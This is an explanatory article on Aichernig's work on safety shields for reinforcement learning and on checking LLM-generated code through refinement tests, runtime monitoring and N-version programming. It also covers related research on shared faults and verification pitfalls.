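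For each action *a* in each state *s* of the learned MDP, a program calculates v(s, a), the highest achievable probability of staying safe over the next few steps after taking that action. The shield blocks *a* if

v(s, a) < λ · v(s, best),

where "best" is the safest action available in that state. The experiments looked two steps ahead and set λ to 0.95. If the safest action has a safety probability of 0.9, the shield blocks every action below 0.855. Because the threshold depends on the safest action, the agent always has at least one move left, even when every move is risky.

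At first the shield allows every action. After every 1,000 training episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all the recordings and computes a new shield. The MDP contains only what matters for safety, in these experiments the type of ground and the position of any neighbouring pits. During training the shield treats an action with unknown consequences as harmless, since the agent would otherwise never explore. For use after training, the researchers recommend treating such actions as violations.

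They tested the method in 24 grid worlds of three types, each in eight sizes, and repeated every experiment 30 times. In the largest world with walls, the shielded agents fell into far fewer pits and reliably reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still did not reach it consistently after 30,000. In the smallest worlds of this type, the shield made hardly any difference, and the learned MDPs were larger than the worlds. The shield also made hardly any difference in the second type, at any size, where the agents found safe paths without help. In the third type, where the route ran close to the pits, the shield helped in the larger worlds, but the results varied more between repetitions.

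Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot enforce absolute safety, because the agent has to fall into some pits before the model can include them. A guarantee computed on a learned model holds for the system only to the extent that the model is accurate. For example, a model checker would confirm that the two-state button never jams. The 2019 experiments on learning MDPs include a less artificial case, a protocol by which two processes agree on the result of a coin toss. The true model had 272 states, but the learned model had only 163, because the system rarely reaches many of the others. The probability that the two processes finish with different results could reach 10.7 per cent in the true model but was zero in the learned one.

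## Checking code written by language models

Large language models write code quickly, but nothing guarantees that the code is correct. Aichernig and Klaus Havelund of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have worked on ways of checking it. They began by testing a program at each stage of its development and later proposed having programs monitor each other while in use.

### Test-based refinement

*AI-Assisted Programming with Test-based Refinement* (Aichernig and Havelund, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of ChatGPT, which seemed unable to produce large, complex programs from a description in English and offered no guarantees for the programs it wrote. Aichernig and Havelund therefore asked it for a very abstract program first and then for a more detailed version. Researchers traditionally prove that each version refines the last, but such proofs are hard even with software to help. Aichernig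 and Havelund instead used property-based testing, which checks a general property on many automatically generated inputs. For example, reversing a list twice should give back the original. ScalaCheck, the library they used, tries 100 random inputs by default.

ChatGPT wrote both the programs and the tests. Aichernig and Havelund acknowledged that someone then has to check the tests, but expected short properties to be easier to review than the code.

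Their example is a controller for a one-lane bridge between the mainland and an island. It comes from Abrial's tutorial for Event-B, a method based on proof. The abstract program leaves out the bridge and stores only *n*, the number of cars on the island. It admits another car only if *n* is below a limit *d*. The refined program adds the bridge and stores three numbers: *a* cars on the bridge heading for the island, *b* cars on the island and *c* cars on the bridge heading back. The mapping between the two levels is n = a + b + c, so the abstract program counts cars on the bridge as being on the island.

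Suppose the limit is 10 and the refined program has a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0, which corresponds to n = 5. When a car drives onto the bridge from the mainland, *a* rises to 3 and the new total corresponds to n = 6. The abstract program, making the same move from n = 5, also arrives at 6, so the two levels agree. If s is the detailed state, f the mapping, and N₁ and N₂ the abstract and detailed versions of the move, the test requires

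N₁(f(s)) = f(N₂(s)).

A car that drives from the bridge onto the island changes *a* and *b* but not their sum. The abstract program has no such move, so here the test checks that *n* stays the same.

The test sketched in the paper can miss errors that refinement is supposed to rule out. Each move has a precondition that determines when the program may make it. The test compares the two results only if both preconditions hold, and otherwise it passes. Suppose ChatGPT had omitted the capacity check from the refined program. With ten cars already there, the abstract program's precondition would not hold, so the test would pass without trying the refined move, which would have let in an eleventh car.

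Aichernig and Havelund therefore need separate tests to check that every move preserves the invariants, the conditions that must hold in every state. Starting with ten cars, such a test would end with eleven and fail. Only these tests check the one-way rule. If the refined program let a car onto the bridge against oncoming traffic, the total would still rise by one on both levels and the comparison would succeed. A program that refuses every car passes both kinds of test because it never breaks a rule, so another test is needed to check that cars can cross.

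### Where ChatGPT went wrong

Aichernig and Havelund developed the bridge in two styles. One uses a single method for each move, with its preconditions at the top, and took 17 prompts. The other is an object-oriented design in which several methods in different classes carry out each move. It took 80 prompts, 56 of them to get a correct refinement test. That test also compared whether the move had succeeded on both levels, so it would detect a refined program that moved a car when the abstract program rejected the move.

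They found the first style easier to check by eye and suspected that it might be easier for ChatGPT too, but this is a guess based on only one example.

One mistake shows why people had to review the tests. In the object-oriented program, a car that left the island vanished, because the code subtracted it from the island without adding it to the mainland. ChatGPT's first test also expected one car fewer on the island and no change on the mainland, so the faulty program would have passed. Aichernig and Havelund noticed the error and had ChatGPT correct the test, which the program then failed. They pasted the failure message into ChatGPT without comment, and it repaired the program.

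This suggested an automatic loop between a testing tool and a language model, but the same procedure did not always work. At one point they fed one failure message after another back to the model and made no progress until they added a hint. In the end they had to correct part of the refinement test by hand.

Reading the code took the most effort, since ChatGPT did not mark its changes and they had to reread everything after every prompt. The tests were easier to understand, as they had hoped, and they concluded that short, readable specifications become important for judging generated code. They advised caution about the results because prompting is an informal process, and warned that much better models could quickly make such research obsolete.

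### Programs that monitor each other

In *Correct-ish by Design*, published in October 2025, Aichernig and Havelund used runtime monitoring, which checks a system's behaviour while it is in use. Their example was SAFER, a small propulsive backpack that lets an astronaut return after becoming separated from the spacecraft during a spacewalk. According to *Modeling and Validating Hybrid Systems Using VDM and Mathematica*, NASA had already chosen SAFER for a guidebook that introduces formal specification and proof. Aichernig and Havelund had a language model turn a specification of SAFER into Python. Two separately generated programs then monitored each other. If the specification allows only one response to the same inputs and the two programs respond differently, at least one is wrong.

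They argue that language models produce code faster than anyone can check it before release, and that faults in that code are inevitable. They conclude that monitoring will complement and "eventually supersede upfront verification".

The premises are a good reason to monitor generated code, but not to stop verifying it. Monitors could replace verification only if they also recognised the faults early enough to prevent harm.

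Wrong answers are difficult to recognize because two programs from one model may contain the same fault and agree. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how often programs from different models fail together. They gave agents based on 23 models the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and asked for versions in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test, and the researchers ran these programs on a million random inputs. 27 of them made no mistakes, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if faults were independent.

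Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far larger than necessary when the points lie almost in a line.

The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing their outputs would reveal an error only if their wrong answers differed. Using another vendor's coding tool helped little, as 55 per cent of the pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, against 65 per cent of those from the same tool. The experiment did not include repeated attempts by the same model in the same language, which would presumably be at least as similar.

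Ron and colleagues still found redundancy useful. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, though it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share. Most of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures.

In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) raised the same concern about a project that produced five implementations of one specification. He noted that people taught in similar ways make similar oversights, and that language models may do the same. He hoped for further research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications that require high dependability.

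Disagreement can still be a useful warning when there is nothing else to compare a program with. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, by Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate, without a specification or a correct program, how likely generated code is to be wrong.

A monitor can also detect a violation too late to undo the harm, such as after an attacker has copied leaked passwords or a faulty program has used an astronaut's propellant. Shields act early enough, but only if they have a model that predicts the danger. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) describes runtime verification that can also anticipate violations, and presents it as a complement to formal methods, which depend on complete models and fixed assumptions. The evidence supports using monitoring as a complement better than it supports the claim that monitoring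 will replace upfront verification.

### Cheaper code and cheaper proofs

In 2024, Aichernig and Havelund thought that prompting could not produce large programs. Language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The project Thomas discussed used a 23,000-line specification and produced implementations in five languages. These developments strengthen Aichernig and Havelund's premise that people cannot check generated code as fast as models produce it.

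However, AI also writes proofs that a computer can check step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI. This weakens the premise that upfront verification cannot keep pace, which rests largely on the human effort that proofs used to require. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, almost the reverse of Aichernig and Havelund's forecast. He argues that generated code can benefit greatly from stronger verification, and that language models make the notoriously difficult tools easier to use (summarised in Willison, 2025).

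A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that anyone who wants to prove a generated system correct must first write a complete and flawless formal specification of it, which is difficult for a messy real-world system. In the experiments of *TrustedCode* (2026), a language model translates AI-written Python into the language of the verification tool Why3 and also writes the specification. If the tool reports errors, the model tries again. A mistake in the Python may therefore end up in the specification as intended behaviour, and the proof can succeed despite the mistake.

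The verification software can also be wrong. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes an automatic audit of control programs written by a language model. When one component could not translate a piece of code, it kept outdated values, so it "proved" a safety property for 63 programs, including the best one, without considering their actual calculations. The researchers fixed the defect before producing their final results and concluded that verification tools for generated code need their own tests.

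Monitoring helps with such errors because it shows what the program does on real hardware and in its real surroundings, whereas a proof relies on assumptions about them. Monitoring will therefore remain useful however easy proofs become to produce. But easier proofs also make developers less likely to abandon upfront verification, especially for software whose failures they cannot repair afterwards.

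### The AISoLA tracks

Aichernig also helps organise discussion of these questions at AISoLA, an AI conference that invites philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Wolfgang Ahrendt and Havelund ran its first track on AI-assisted programming in 2023, and the bridge paper appeared in the conference volume, Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2025). Aichernig co-wrote the introduction to the 2024 track, *AI Assisted Programming* (Ahrendt, Aichernig and Havelund, 2025), and was one of the track's three organisers in 2025.

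Ahrendt, Aichernig and Havelund (2026) warn in *AI Assisted Programming (AISoLA 2025 Track Introduction)* that even alert programmers fall victim to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Language models produce the most probable output, which can be coherent and still wrong. The track's organisers welcome the gains in productivity and the chance for non-experts to program. They ask what role tests, models, specifications and proofs should play alongside AI-written code, and whether language models can improve these methods in turn.

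The fifteen talks they describe include work on both monitoring and upfront verification. Khashayar Etemadi and colleagues have a language model extract properties from a system's code and documentation. They turn these properties into tests, which they use before release and then again as monitors. Havelund, Itay Cohen and Doron Peled generate monitors from requirements in English. Because such requirements are often ambiguous, their tool offers several interpretations and refines them with the user's help. Jonas Schiffl and colleagues use proof to check smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A developer specifies the required properties, a language model writes the code, and verification tools check it against the specification. Because the specification does not come from the model that writes the code, this approach avoids the circularity in *TrustedCode*.

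In a joint talk, Aichernig, Cheng Wang, Florian Lorber and Edi Muškardin apply automata learning to generated code. They start with a state machine whose behaviour they know and automatically translate it into an English description. A language model writes a Python program from the description, and AALpy learns a state machine from the program. Comparing this machine with the original gives a similarity score. Any input sequence on which the two machines differ can be given back to the language model to help it repair the program.

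The learned model can be compared with the original state machine, an independent reference that learned models usually lack. In the first experiments, which used randomly generated machines, four language models differed in accuracy and robustness. The method seems most useful for evaluating language models, since an ordinary code generator can already turn a finished state machine into a program.

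### Public views on AI

Aichernig's public comments on AI are technical. In his papers with Havelund and his interviews from 2020, he discusses how to make learning systems and AI-written code dependable. He does not comment there on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risks or the regulation of AI. His 2020 call for minimum standards concerned software in general. His silence on these subjects does not indicate a position on them.
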